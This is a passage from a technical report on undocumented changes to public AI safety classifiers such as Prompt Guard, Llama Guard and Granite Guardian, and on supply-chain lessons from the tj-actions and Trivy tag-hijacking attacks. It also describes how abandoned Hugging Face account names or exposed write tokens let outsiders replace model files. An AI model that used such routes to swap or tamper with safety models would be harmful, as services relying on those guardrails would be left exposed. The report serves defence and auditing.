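- Meta may have replaced the weights with new ones.

Only the last possibility would have changed what users of main received, and the storage total is no evidence that it is more likely than the others. An auditor could settle the question by checking the pointer file for model.safetensors in each commit on main. If the SHA-256 hash is always the same, the weights on main have never changed, and the second copy came from somewhere else. An auditor could also compare the hash of the weight file in Niansuh's copy with that of Meta's current file. If they match, users who download the model today get the same weights as users did in 2024.

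The November 2025 modification may also have been a card edit, since all the known changes to Prompt Guard concern the card. On 23 July 2024, Xenova's *Fix example code indentation* replaced 22 lines. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so the earlier code might not have run. In May 2025, betodepaola's *Fixing tutorial links* proposed replacing two lines, but the hub later showed a merge conflict in README.md. Such conflicts arise when someone has since changed the same part of the file on main, so Meta had probably edited the card separately.

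Version numbers elsewhere don't help much. Microsoft's Azure catalogue has its own copy of the original Prompt Guard, and the page for it, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), lists "Version: 2" and a last update in July 2024. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a different model that also comes in an 86-million-parameter size, so an audit report that mentions "Prompt Guard 86M, version 2" could mean either.

### A detector with unchanged weights

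Protect AI also publishes its own safety models, and the history of its first prompt-injection detector is much easier to interpret. Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023) gives a date and a short hash for each of its first 17 commits. On 25 November 2023, the training software uploaded the model after each of three training rounds, with messages such as "Training in progress, epoch 3". Protect AI added a version in the ONNX format the same day.

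Someone who loaded the standard version of Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* in September 2025 got the same model as someone who loaded it in December 2023. In September 2025, the file list still showed "Training in progress, epoch 3" beside the main weight file. The configuration and tokenizer had last changed even earlier, after the first round of training. The only commit since April 2024 was a README edit.

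Services that used the converted files can't assume the same. On 22 March 2024, Protect AI uploaded two files, deleted the "ov" folder and uploaded model_optimized.onnx. The folder probably contained a version for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. Code that loaded the model from that folder would have stopped working, and its operator would have noticed. A service that switched to the optimised ONNX file could get slightly different scores without any error. An auditor who had checked only the main weights would have missed both changes.

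A repository's storage total can also exceed the size of its weights for ordinary reasons. The files in this one came to 2.27 GB, about three times the size of the 738 MB weight file, and the ONNX versions probably account for most of the difference. Prompt Guard's file list has no ONNX folder, so something else must account for its extra gigabyte.

### Template and configuration edits without a description

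Publishers have also changed the templates of other safety models soon after release. In April 2024, pcuenq opened a pull request, *template-format*, that changed the chat template of Meta's Llama Guard 2, and a colleague merged it the same day. Its description field reads "No description provided", and the hub's summary shows one line added and one removed.

The one-line edit to Llama Guard 2's template may have changed more than the line count suggests, because publishers often store the whole template as a single line in the tokenizer's configuration file. Correcting a space and rewriting every harm category would both appear as a one-line change. The edit's title suggests it concerned formatting, which can still affect verdicts. Anyone who tested the model in its first days may have used a different template from later evaluators.

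IBM's Granite Guardian models, which answer yes or no when asked whether a message fits a particular risk, are a better-documented example. In March 2025, IBM merged a pull request by mrutkows, *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser and README example*, into the 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3.2. It has no description either, but its title gives a reason for the change. The program llama.cpp couldn't process the old template properly, so some users probably couldn't run the model as IBM intended.

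The same contributor, mrutkows, proposed a matching change to a smaller version of the model in *Update tokenizer jinja template to support llama.cpp parser*. The template change again counts as one line, but the old line defines 13 risks and is thousands of characters long. The diff also corrects a sample prompt on the model card to match wording already in the template. The old sample asked whether "the user message" was harmful, and the new one asks about "the last user message".

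In a conversation with several messages, a model given the old sample could judge the wrong message. IBM warns in the model card that departing from the specified template "may lead to unexpected, potentially unsafe, or harmful outputs". A developer who had copied the sample departed from the template without knowing it. The diff contains no test results, so it's unclear how often the wording changed a verdict.

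In December 2024, IBM accepted an edit from mnagired that removed one line from the configuration of Granite Guardian 3.1. The edit was titled *Update config.json* and had no description. The diff would show which line was removed, but a developer who saw only the title couldn't tell whether to retest the model.

Meta and IBM both made these changes in public commits, and the changes look like deliberate fixes for known problems, but a commit title doesn't notify users.

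Users of general-purpose models have complained about the same practice. In 2024, ArthurZ's *Update config.json*, which had no description, changed a file in one of Meta's Llama repositories. One user asked whose job it was to accept such changes, and whether someone at Meta could review the files for all the models. The user added that "better communication from meta would go a long way".

More informative messages take little extra effort. A listing by Palo Alto Networks for a general-purpose model, with entries up to July 2026, includes at least three repairs to the chat template. Their titles name the affected parts, such as the handling of tool calls or missing values. A developer whose service doesn't use tools could skip repairs to tool-call handling and concentrate on the others.

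### New weights under an old name, and old weights under a new one

The clearest cases of changed models come from small projects. In June 2026, PraneshJs's *PromptGuard* repository, which is unrelated to Meta's model and was then about five days old, received a commit with the message "improved model on short questions". The commit changed the configuration and, judging by the message, the weights. The developer evidently expected different verdicts on short questions and had presumably seen some. The commit message doesn't specify how many verdicts changed or whether those on longer inputs got worse.

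Two months later, devsdaddy made a commit called "Update to v.1.2.0" to *ogl-mini*, a small guard that also looks for personal data, less than a day after creating the repository. The commit included new copies of the README and at least one model file. Its message gives a version number, so the update was documented and an evaluator can report having tested version 1.2.0.

Another small classifier, enguard's *small-guard-32m-en-prompt-safety-nvidia-aegis*, has a history much like that of Aegis. It has at least three commits with the message "Upload folder using huggingface_hub", mixed with README uploads that also have automatic messages. These messages don't show whether enguard retrained the model each time or a script uploaded the same files again.

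NVIDIA has done the reverse, renaming a model without changing its repository address or adapter. The company published *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* in early 2025. The repository had three commits that March, and the adapter came from a single upload. A later edit by Varshney changed only the README, renaming the model "Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2" and giving the training dataset a new name.

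NVIDIA disclosed the name change, describing the model as "formerly known as" NemoGuard on both the model card and its download page, *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Content Safety*. A reader who finds one paper on NemoGuard and another on Safety Guard V2 could still easily mistake the second model for a successor and compare their scores as evidence of progress, when the papers may well have tested the same weights.

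### The cases compared

| Case | What changed | How it was announced | Known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive 1.0 | Adapter uploaded three times, perhaps with identical bytes; prompt information and template edited | Commit messages, with the default text for the uploads | None known |
| Aegis Permissive 1.0 | Training prompt and a warning about its limits proposed for the card, and probably added | Pull-request title | None measured; category codes differ between the two prompts |
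| Llama Guard 3 8B | Template added early; configuration and card edited; checksum file deleted | Commit messages | None known |
| Prompt Guard 86M | Card edited; second stored weight file likely, origin unknown | Pull-request title for the sample code | None known |
| Protect AI's first detector | ONNX files and card; main weights unchanged | Commit messages | None for the main version; unknown for ONNX |
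| Llama Guard 2 | Chat template | Pull-request title, no description | None known |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | Chat template and sample prompt | Pull-request title giving the reason, no description | None measured; the old sample could direct the model to the wrong message |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | One line of the configuration | Pull-request title, no description | None known |
| PraneshJs's PromptGuard | Configuration and probably weights | Commit message describing an improvement | Better on short questions, according to the developer; no figures |
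| ogl-mini | At least one model file, and the card | Version number in the commit message | None known |
| enguard's small classifier | Folder uploaded at least three times, perhaps with identical bytes | Default commit messages | None known |
| NemoGuard 8B | Model's name on the card | "Formerly known as" note | None expected, since the commit changed only the card |

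## How often published models change without documentation

The histories of a dozen safety models show that publishers edit files with little notice, but not how common this is. Several research teams have counted changes across thousands of models on Hugging Face and found that weight files change often and that few models have a version number in their names. None counted safety models separately, so the rate of silent revision among them is unknown.

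### Where the 40.87% figure comes from

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) contains the figure that looks most like a rate of silent revision, but the paper's tables don't support the abstract's description of it. According to the abstract, model names and documentation fail to reflect 40.87% of changes to weight files.

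The team began with 196,211 language models that were on Hugging Face on 17 March 2024. They kept the 52,227 that had a stated size and a base model identified in their configuration or name. A script found 1,282,874 file changes in the commits to these models' repositories, and the team sorted the changes by file extension. Weight files accounted for 524,419 changes, data and configuration files for about 34% of the total, and documentation for about 11%.

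The 40.87% is the share of all file changes, announced or not, that were made to weight files, so it does not measure how often publishers leave changes undocumented.

To find out which changes had been declared, the team looked at model names. Their script searched for a "v" followed by a number, as in v1 or v1.2, and found one in 3,471 names, or 6.64% of the models. The paper divides 3,471 by the number of weight-file changes to get 0.66%, then subtracts this from 40.87% and calls the remaining 40.21% "implicit" changes. But the two percentages have different bases:

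| Calculation | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| 524,419 ÷ 1,282,874 | 40.9% | All file changes |
| 3,471 ÷ 524,419 | 0.66% | Weight-file changes |
| 3,471 ÷ 1,282,874 | 0.27% | All file changes |

The 3,471 figure counts models, while the other two figures count changes, so percentages calculated from them don't measure silent revision. A model called "example-v2" adds one to the 3,471 whether its publisher later replaced the weights thirty times or never. If all three figures counted changes, silent revisions would make up about 40.6% of all file changes, or 99.3% of weight-file changes.

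A repository's name is also a poor indicator of later changes. As Ajibode and colleagues note, publishers often create a new repository for a new version, so an existing repository keeps its name even when its files change. The subtraction ignores version notes on model cards and in commit messages, so a publisher who reported every change on the card would still appear to have made only implicit ones. The script also misses version numbers without a "v", so it would treat Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B as a model with no version.

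### What the count of changes includes

The 524,419 weight-file changes almost certainly include first uploads, which are not revisions. The paper gives an average of 12 changes for each model that had any, which implies about 43,700 such models, or 84% of the sample. It would be surprising if so many publishers had later replaced their weights, but the share makes sense if adding the first weight file counts as a change. The documentation figures also suggest that first uploads are counted. The same calculation gives about 65% of models with a documentation change, close to the 67% that the paper reports have a model card.

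(One table in the paper appears to put the share of models with weight-file changes at 32.81%. But that column adds up to 100% across the five types of file, and one model can have changes of several types, so it can't be a share of models.)

A single release can also produce many changes, because large models usually come in several weight files and some repositories contain the same weights in two formats. Sorting by extension probably also counts some other files as weights. For example, the team counted ".model" as a weight format, but that extension is common for tokenizer vocabularies, and training software often saves its settings in a ".bin" file.

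Training runs inflate the count further because some training software uploads a checkpoint, an intermediate copy of the model, at regular intervals. In the data from Ajibode and colleagues, files in PyTorch's own formats account for a tenth of all weight-file changes. Those changes come from only about 1,600 models, an average of 32 each, which is consistent with automatic uploads.

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits, while one repository had 97,237. It attributes the abnormally high counts mostly to automatic commits, such as one for every training step, which give "an illusion of high maintenance". Half of all commits came within 27 minutes of the previous one, too soon for anyone to have published an evaluation of the earlier files. But the mean gap was 52.6 days, so some commits came months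 later, and these can make a published evaluation out of date.

After these corrections, the 2024 data still show real differences in bytes between weight files, because the team compared file hashes. They also show that few publishers put a version number in a model's name. Where version numbers exist, they are of little use, because the kinds of change in "major" versions such as v2 did not differ significantly from those in "minor" versions such as v1.1. But the data don't show how many models received new weights after release, or how many of those updates went unreported.

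The sample probably also left out Meta's original Llama Guard, the best-known safety model of the time, because it is behind a licence form and the team excluded 1,497 models that require users to request access. Most of the other safety models discussed so far, including Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard and Qwen3Guard, came out after the March 2024 cut-off.

### Commits and tagged releases

In a larger study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño Fernández, Cabañas and colleagues (2026) classified changes by purpose. They analysed over 680,000 commits from 100,000 models, along with 2,251 releases from 202 of them. A language model labelled commits using the title, the list of changed files and any edits to configuration files. This method can identify a commit that probably concerns training, but it can't show whether new weights behave differently. It also ignores the text of README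 edits, where a publisher might have announced the change.

The team collected its commit data in November 2023, when Hugging Face had about 380,000 models. Only a little over 550 of these, or about one in 700, used tags to mark releases. Evaluators could therefore almost never cite a tagged release and had to record the commit hash instead.

The same data are partly reassuring. Edits to weight files often came with edits to the README, so many publishers may have described what they changed, although training software can generate a README automatically and an edit made alongside new weights need not mention them. Popular models tended to start out more mature, with fewer foundational commits in their public history. A widely used safety model from a large company may therefore change less after release than the average model on the hub, though its publisher may do the early work in private.

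### Whether the changes affected performance

Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face*, tried to separate changes that alter a model's behaviour from those that don't. From more than 1.7 million models, they filtered out those with empty cards or incomplete configurations and sampled 1,000 of the rest. The sample yielded 536 models with 4,297 performance figures, which they extracted from successive versions of the model cards with the help of GPT-5. They treated a model's behaviour as preserved if its reported accuracy or similar score stayed the same from one commit to the next.

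Reported performance changed at least once in 89 models, or 16.6%. This figure covers models whose cards give new numbers, so it mostly captures changes that publishers documented. A silent revision doesn't change the numbers on the card, so this method would classify it as no change.

One of Jia and colleagues' examples, Falconsai's detector of sexually explicit images, is close to a safety model. Its model card reported 98% accuracy through several commits between November 2023 and May 2025, which they take as a sign that its behaviour was preserved. There is no evidence that Falconsai replaced the weights without rerunning the test, but the card would show the same figure if it had.

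The statistical results are weak too. Among 24 text-classification models, the category that includes many safety models, reported accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -4.7 to 15.4. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have had too few models to detect an effect, but they also suggest that intervals containing zero mean behaviour was preserved. That doesn't follow, because an average near zero can result from large gains in some models and large losses in others, and an interval this wide is compatible with a substantial change.

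They also describe changes of up to 15 percentage points in accuracy as "acceptable" because most models stayed within that range. This would be far too lenient for a guardrail. A safety model that fell from 95% to 80% accuracy would make four times as many mistakes and still count as acceptable.

In another case from the same paper, a model of police stops in New York caught more of the actual positives after it was changed (73.4%, up from 70.7%), but a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct (78%, down from 81.9%).

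The commit titles in the sample would not have helped much in identifying what had changed. Among matches for the maintenance-related keywords the researchers searched for, "update" accounted for 95.6% and "security" for 0.1%.

### Why notices are missing or hard to find

Publishers' accounts suggest that most missing documentation is due to lack of time. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face. Only 22% said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models. About two-thirds said time pressure often or always gets in the way, while about one in eight gave competitive concerns as a frequent reason.

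The survey was small, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. Its questions covered documentation in general, not notices of later changes. Still, a publisher who has no time to finish a card at release probably has even less time to update it after a small fix.

Users may also miss the notices that do exist. Publishers and users gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 types of information belong. For example, two-thirds of publishers put training settings in the README, while users most often expected them in a configuration file. Users can likewise miss a change log if the publisher keeps it somewhere they don't look.

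Some of these notices are on another site. Many publishers develop a model's code on GitHub and distribute the weights through Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 model families, with 904 variants on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and work often paused on one while it continued on the other.

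An Indonesian language model in the study had no activity on Hugging Face from late June to late September 2020. During July and August, its developer updated the model card, corrected model names and added a training script on GitHub. Only a few of these updates later reached Hugging Face. The team measured only the timing of commits and did not trace individual fixes between the sites, so the average lag does not measure how long a known error stays in a published model.

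Research on model cards mostly compares one model with another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when someone builds a new model from an existing one, the new card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than the original, or roughly half its length. This suggests that warnings and instructions get lost as people adapt models. The comparison doesn't show how a single card changes over time, or whether publishers edit the card when they replace the weights.

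### How many projects would receive a changed model

A silent revision reaches only the services that download the new files. None of these studies reports how many projects load a model without pinning it to a commit, which we would need to know to estimate how many services a revision reaches. Ajibode and colleagues found 169,314 applications on GitHub whose code explicitly imports models from Hugging Face. That count indicates the scale of use, but not how many applications pin the models they load.

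Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, came closest to having the necessary data. They examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects and used software to find each line of code that loads a model. Projects added, removed or replaced a model between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, about 14%. Changes to ordinary software libraries were three times as common.

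The team identified each model by its name. If a publisher replaced a model's weights while a project kept the same name in its code, the comparison would show no change. This may explain part of the difference between models and libraries, since the team could count a new version number as a change to a library but had no equivalent for models. The 14% therefore measures how often developers decide to use different models and does not measure how often models change without a decision by the developer.

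The same software could be extended to produce the missing count. It already identifies the model name that code passes to functions such as from_pretrained. It could also read the revision setting and sort projects by whether they specify a branch, a tag, a full commit hash or nothing. The extension would be modest because tools that flag unpinned downloads already exist. The count would cover only public code, and companies that run guardrails in private services may pin revisions more or less carefully.

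### How to measure the rate for safety models

*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience, and gives a change to a safety classifier as an example. This definition is narrower than silent revision in that it requires an effect on behaviour, but it also covers systems whose files are never public.

*Silent Revision* (2026) examines the published safety policies of AI companies rather than models, but the problem is similar. It identifies nine policy documents that companies replaced without changing the version label, and judges whether each difference is material. Many were trivial, such as OpenAI's changes to punctuation or a link that Anthropic added. One edit to Meta's policy was material because it altered the condition for withholding a model from release. A count of replaced files would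 not distinguish that edit from the trivial ones.

A study of safety models could combine these ideas as follows:

1. **Choose the models in advance.** The researchers list all public safety models above a certain number of downloads, including those behind a licence form. Fixing the list before anyone looks at the histories prevents known cases from inflating the rate.
2. **Record file hashes every day for a year.** The record covers the weights, tokenizer, configuration, template and any code on the main branch, with adapters and their base models included. Thanks to pointer files, this needs little storage. A daily record also preserves evidence that an owner might later delete.
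3. **Group related commits.** The count starts when a model becomes public, and changes less than a day apart count as one revision. This removes first uploads and most of the duplicates from uploads in several parts. Repositories that are still receiving training checkpoints need a separate category.
4. **Search for a notice.** Two people independently check the model card, change log, version numbers and the publisher's announcements. They record commit messages separately.
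5. **Compare the verdicts.** The researchers save the old and new files, run both on the same labelled messages and count the verdicts that differ.

The study should report the number of silent revisions per model per year, the share of models with at least one, and the share of revisions that changed any verdicts. It should count edits to the model card separately from edits to files the model uses, since the card is likely to change most often. Weighting the results by downloads would show whether the changes are concentrated in little-used models.

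Even a small study would narrow the range considerably. Suppose researchers followed 200 models for a year and found that 10 had a silent revision that changed verdicts. The estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 9%. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below 2%. These ranges assume the models are independent, which is optimistic, because one company often publishes several safety models and may update them all in the same way.

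## Lessons from software supply chains

Programmers have long relied on code that other people publish under a name and a version number. Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, distribute this code much as model hubs distribute weights. A program's software supply chain is all the outside code it uses, plus the people and systems that produce that code. Attackers have repeatedly compromised supply chains by changing what a trusted name points to. The defences developers built in response also help against silent revisions, though some don't work for weights.

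### tj-actions: one malicious commit behind every version

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects, such as testing a change or publishing a release. A job can load ready-made tools, called actions, from other people's repositories. It usually specifies them by name and tag, as in tj-actions/changed-files@v39, just as code loads a model from a hub by name and revision.

In March 2025, over 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a proposed change touches. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructs how an attacker took it over. The attacker had stolen an access token (a credential that programs use instead of a password) that allowed them to write to the repository. They added a malicious commit disguised as the work of a bot that proposes routine updates,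 and the repository merged it automatically. They then moved the existing version tags, from v1 to v45.0.7 according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, to that commit.

A project that had used v39 safely for months therefore received the malicious code on its next run, with no change to its own files. The code copied credentials from the machine's memory into the job's log, which anyone can read if the project is public. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told organisations in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) to find every use of the action between 12 March and midday on 15 March, and to replace any exposed credentials. Projects that had pinned a full commit hash were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), an article promoting a related webinar.

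The attacker had obtained the token by pointing a tag in another project, reviewdog/action-setup, at malicious code. An automated job in the changed-files repository used the action tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which in turn loaded reviewdog/action-setup, and the malicious code captured the token when the job ran. The maintainers of changed-files lost control of their project because of a change to a dependency of one of its dependencies.

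The attacker first targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One of its projects ran the malicious code, but Unit 42 found that the attacker could not use the company's secrets or publish packages.

### Trivy: the same kind of attack a year later

On 19 March 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to take over much of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub Actions, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it, to credential-stealing code. The trivy-action tags pointed to that code for about 12 hours, and the setup-trivy tags for about four. Trent (2026) writes in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* that the attack spread to other projects, including LiteLLM, a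 library for calling many language models.

The malicious code ran before the scan and then let it finish normally. *Stop trusting mutable references*, advice from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, notes that every affected workflow looked fine even though none were. A bad revision of a safety model can go unnoticed in the same way.

Recovery can also go wrong. Zanki (2026) reports in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* that two compromised GitHub actions came back online in September 2026 with their malicious tags still in place, exposing thousands of repositories.

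### Versions that nobody can overwrite

The attacker moved every trivy-action tag except 0.35.0, which the maintainers had published after turning on GitHub's immutable releases option. GitHub made the option available to all users in October 2025 (*Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025). It locks a release's tag to one commit and prevents changes to the attached files. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, a publisher can delete the release but can never reuse the tag name, even after deleting the repository and creating a new one with the same name. npm and PyPI likewise don't let publishers replace a file under a version they have already released.

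Tags do move where no such rule applies. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) compared successive copies of public repositories in Software Heritage, an archive of source code. They found 10.2 million tag alterations in 188,713 repositories, or 0.41% of the repositories that had at least one tag and two archived states. Most of these alterations were deletions. In 626,008 cases the tag moved, and 68% of those moves changed the content it pointed to. Nearly all the others changed only details such as a commit's date or message.

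These figures probably undercount the changes, since the archive misses a tag that moves and moves back between two visits. They also include innocent changes, such as corrections to a faulty release, so they don't measure how often attackers move tags.

Some publishers have voluntarily stopped using movable tags. GoReleaser, a tool for publishing software, used to offer its latest test build under the tag "nightly". Each test build now has a permanent name that includes a short commit hash. GoReleaser's developers explain that users of a movable tag can't detect a swapped file "short of hashing every download".

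### Lockfiles with hashes

A lockfile is stored with a project and lists the exact version of everything the project downloads, usually with a hash for each item. The project's code can then use readable names, while the lockfile determines which content those names refer to. If a download doesn't match its hash, the installation stops.

GitHub Actions had no lockfiles until October 2026. Before then, developers who wanted to lock an action to a fixed version had to write its 40-character commit hash into their job files. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that only 6.3% of 382 sampled job files pinned any action by commit hash. Among the 222 from Python projects, the share was 2.7%. GitHub (2026) conceded in its security roadmap that commit hashes are "hard to manage at scale".

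Lockfiles make this easier. In an example from *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026), the job file first contains a long hash with the comment "v7.0.1". One command replaces these with actions/checkout@v7.0.1 and records the commit in a separate lockfile. According to GitHub (2026), jobs run the recorded commit even if the tag later moves.

The lockfile also covers actions that other actions load, whose versions may not be fixed by pinning the outer action. During the Trivy attack, projects that had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025 got safe trivy-action code, but that code loaded setup-trivy without a pin and so could bring in the malicious version. The Eclipse Foundation cites BoostSecurity research showing that 32% of the most popular actions can load changeable parts even when the actions themselves are pinned. Guardrails can have the same weakness. An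 adapter pinned to one commit may load its base model from main, and a pinned safety model may run Python code from a second repository.

Pinning a commit also doesn't show who wrote it. On GitHub, anyone can copy a project into a fork, and the fork's commits can also be reached through the original project's address. The Trivy attacker used this to make malicious code look like part of GitHub's own checkout tool. The Hacker News reports that GitHub's lockfiles now accept only commits on a branch of the original repository. Hugging Face stores pull request commits in the publisher's repository, so a hash found under Meta's name could belong to a change that Meta never accepted. An operator who pins a safety model should check that the commit is on the main branch.

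*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) finds that for npm projects with many layers of dependencies, pinning only the direct ones is ineffective and may even do harm. This is less of a problem for a guardrail's model files, which often come from one or two repositories, than for the many Python libraries that run the model.

Finally, a lockfile can record a version that was bad from the start. The Eclipse Foundation recommends waiting seven days before adopting a new version, unless it is a security fix. The Trivy attacker also published a malicious new release of the scanner, which was available for about three hours. A project that waited a week would have avoided it.

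### Public logs that only grow

A lockfile records what one project downloaded, but not whether other people received the same file under that name. A transparency log is a public list designed to allow this comparison. Each entry typically contains a file's hash and when the entry was added. The log's operator regularly publishes a fingerprint computed from all the entries so far. If the operator later removes or edits an entry, anyone who saved an earlier fingerprint can detect the change.

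The Trivy maintainers used such a log to check release 0.69.2, which predates their use of immutable releases. Its log entries show that the maintainers' system signed the files on 1 March, 18 days before the attacker moved the tags. A copy that matches the signature therefore can't be a replacement made on 19 March. But the date alone doesn't prove the files were safe, because the first stage of the attack took place in late February.

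GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for organisations on its free plan. Unit 42 thinks this gap helped the attacker behind the tj-actions compromise avoid detection. Rapaport and colleagues recommend that code-hosting sites publish logs of tag changes.

A commit history on Hugging Face resembles a transparency log, but the owner can squash it or delete the repository. An independent log could record which commit each public safety model's main branch pointed to, and when. The log would be small because it would hold only names, times and hashes. An auditor could then check which commit a model's name pointed to on the day of an evaluation, even if the owner had since deleted the files.

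### When someone else controls a model's name

Someone other than the publisher can sometimes gain control of a model's name. When a Hugging Face user deletes their account, the account name becomes available again. Unit 42 found that anyone could then register the name and publish a model at an address that other people's code still used.

The effect users notice depends on what the owner did before leaving. If the owner deleted the account and its models, downloads fail, which at least warns users that something has changed. If the owner first transferred the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. Hugging Face has good reason to do this, since a merger between two companies could otherwise break their customers' code. But if a stranger registers the old account name and publishes a model under the old model name, requests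 go to the stranger's model, and users get no error.

Unit 42 found models listed under abandoned account names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and references to others in thousands of open-source projects. In tests on both companies' platforms, its researchers took over an unused name, gained access to the machine that ran their substitute model, and later removed the harmful code. Google received the report in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose owners have gone and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no equivalent fix at either company. It doesn't name the affected models, so it is unclear whether any were safety models.

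Pinning a commit protects against this kind of takeover. The stranger's repository will normally lack the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the stranger has copied the original history, the pinned commit still contains the original files.

Earlier reports concerned accounts whose owners were still active. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, Lasso Security found exposed tokens in December 2023 that gave access to over 600 accounts belonging to organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. An outsider with a write token can replace a model's files under the publisher's name. Revoking the token ends the access, but the publisher still has to check whether any files changed while the token was exposed.

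The same article describes a weakness in a Hugging Face bot that converts model weights from an older format, which can contain hidden code, to a safer one called safetensors. The bot proposes the new file in a pull request. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could impersonate the bot and send altered files to publishers who trusted it. The article doesn't report how Hugging Face fixed the weakness.

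The attacker in the tj-actions case also posed as a bot, but a careful reviewer could have read the malicious code before accepting it. By contrast, a publisher who receives converted weights can see only that the hash has changed.

### Which lessons carry over to weights

Hashing identifies weights as well as it identifies source code, because it works on any file, but methods for judging whether a change is safe work much less well on weights.

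| Practice in software | Does it carry over to safety models? |
|---|---|
| Lock published versions | Yes |
| Record hashes, including those of nested components | Yes |
| Keep a public log of what each name pointed to | Yes |
| Never reissue an abandoned name | Yes |
| Publish the affected versions and dates after a fault | Yes |
| Read the changes before accepting an update | Partly: people can read templates, settings and code, but not weights |
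| Rebuild the files independently and compare them | Partly: this works for some conversions, but rarely for training |
| Use version numbers to signal compatible changes | No, unless people agree on what counts as compatible |

Publishing the affected versions and dates would take little effort. The advisory on Trivy lists the bad versions, the hours when each was available and the safe replacements. None of the safety model template or configuration edits described earlier came with a comparable notice.

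The analogy with software first fails when a reviewer tries to read the changes. A developer can compare two versions of a library line by line and see, for example, that an update sends data to an unfamiliar address. Retraining a safety model can slightly change nearly all of its billions of weights. Even with both files, a reviewer can't tell from the weights whether the new model will miss more threats, and the only practical way to find out is to test it.

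Independent rebuilding has the same problem. Some software can be rebuilt from its source code to identical bytes, which lets outsiders check that a published program matches its source. Building from source also protected some Trivy users. Homebrew, a popular software installer, builds its official version of Trivy from source, and that version was unaffected because the attacker hadn't put the malicious code in Trivy's main branch.

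Someone retraining a safety model would need the publisher's data, code and settings, and would probably still get different weights. Training involves random choices, and parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Some later steps are easier to repeat, such as merging an adapter into a base model or converting the weights to another format. Someone with the original files can redo these steps and compare the results.

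Version numbering is even harder to apply to safety models. Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which an update from 2.3 to 2.4 should leave existing code working, while an update to 3.0 may break it. A new version of a safety model can keep the same labels and output format, so no code breaks, but make different decisions. If the old and new versions each misjudge 5% of messages, with no overlap, they disagree on 10% of all messages even though their accuracy is identical.

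Whether an update to a safety model is "compatible" depends on the service using it. A version that blocks more messages might suit a platform whose main concern is missed threats, but on a medical help line it might start blocking ordinary questions about overdoses. Publishers could agree on a set of test messages and a maximum share of verdicts that an update may change, but a service whose users write differently from the test messages might still see far more changes.

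### The case for letting files change

The strongest advantage of mutable repositories is that fixes reach users quickly. When a publisher corrects a faulty template on main, every service that downloads main afterwards gets the correction, while a service pinned to an earlier revision keeps the fault until someone updates the pin. Releasing the fix under a new name may reach even fewer people, as the continued use of Meta's first Prompt Guard suggests.

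Changing files in place also saves publishers time, and many have little to spare. They can correct a misleading sentence on a model card without preparing a new release. If every correction required a new version number and a change log, some publishers would probably leave small errors uncorrected.

Locked names can also make recovery harder. After the Trivy attack, the maintainers wanted to restore the old trivy-action tags, but GitHub had started treating the attacker's versions as immutable releases. They had to publish the original code under new names, such as v0.34.0 instead of 0.34.0, and users of the old tags had to edit their job files. Three of the old versions were still missing when GitHub last updated the advisory, 11 days after the attack.

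These arguments support letting the main branch change, but they don't require movable version tags. GitHub lets a project combine changeable branches with fixed tags, since an immutable release locks only its own tag. A model hub could do the same, so that the publisher could correct the card and template on main while evaluators cite a locked v1.0. Tags on Hugging Face can still move, so evaluators there need to record the commit hash as well.

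Operators who lock a service to one version of a safety model would still need to learn about fixes. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes a change to a project when a new version of an action appears, and updates the lockfile entry at the same time. A similar tool for safety models could propose the new commit and list the changed files, so that operators could test the revision before accepting it.

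## Pinning every part of a guardrail and checking the files

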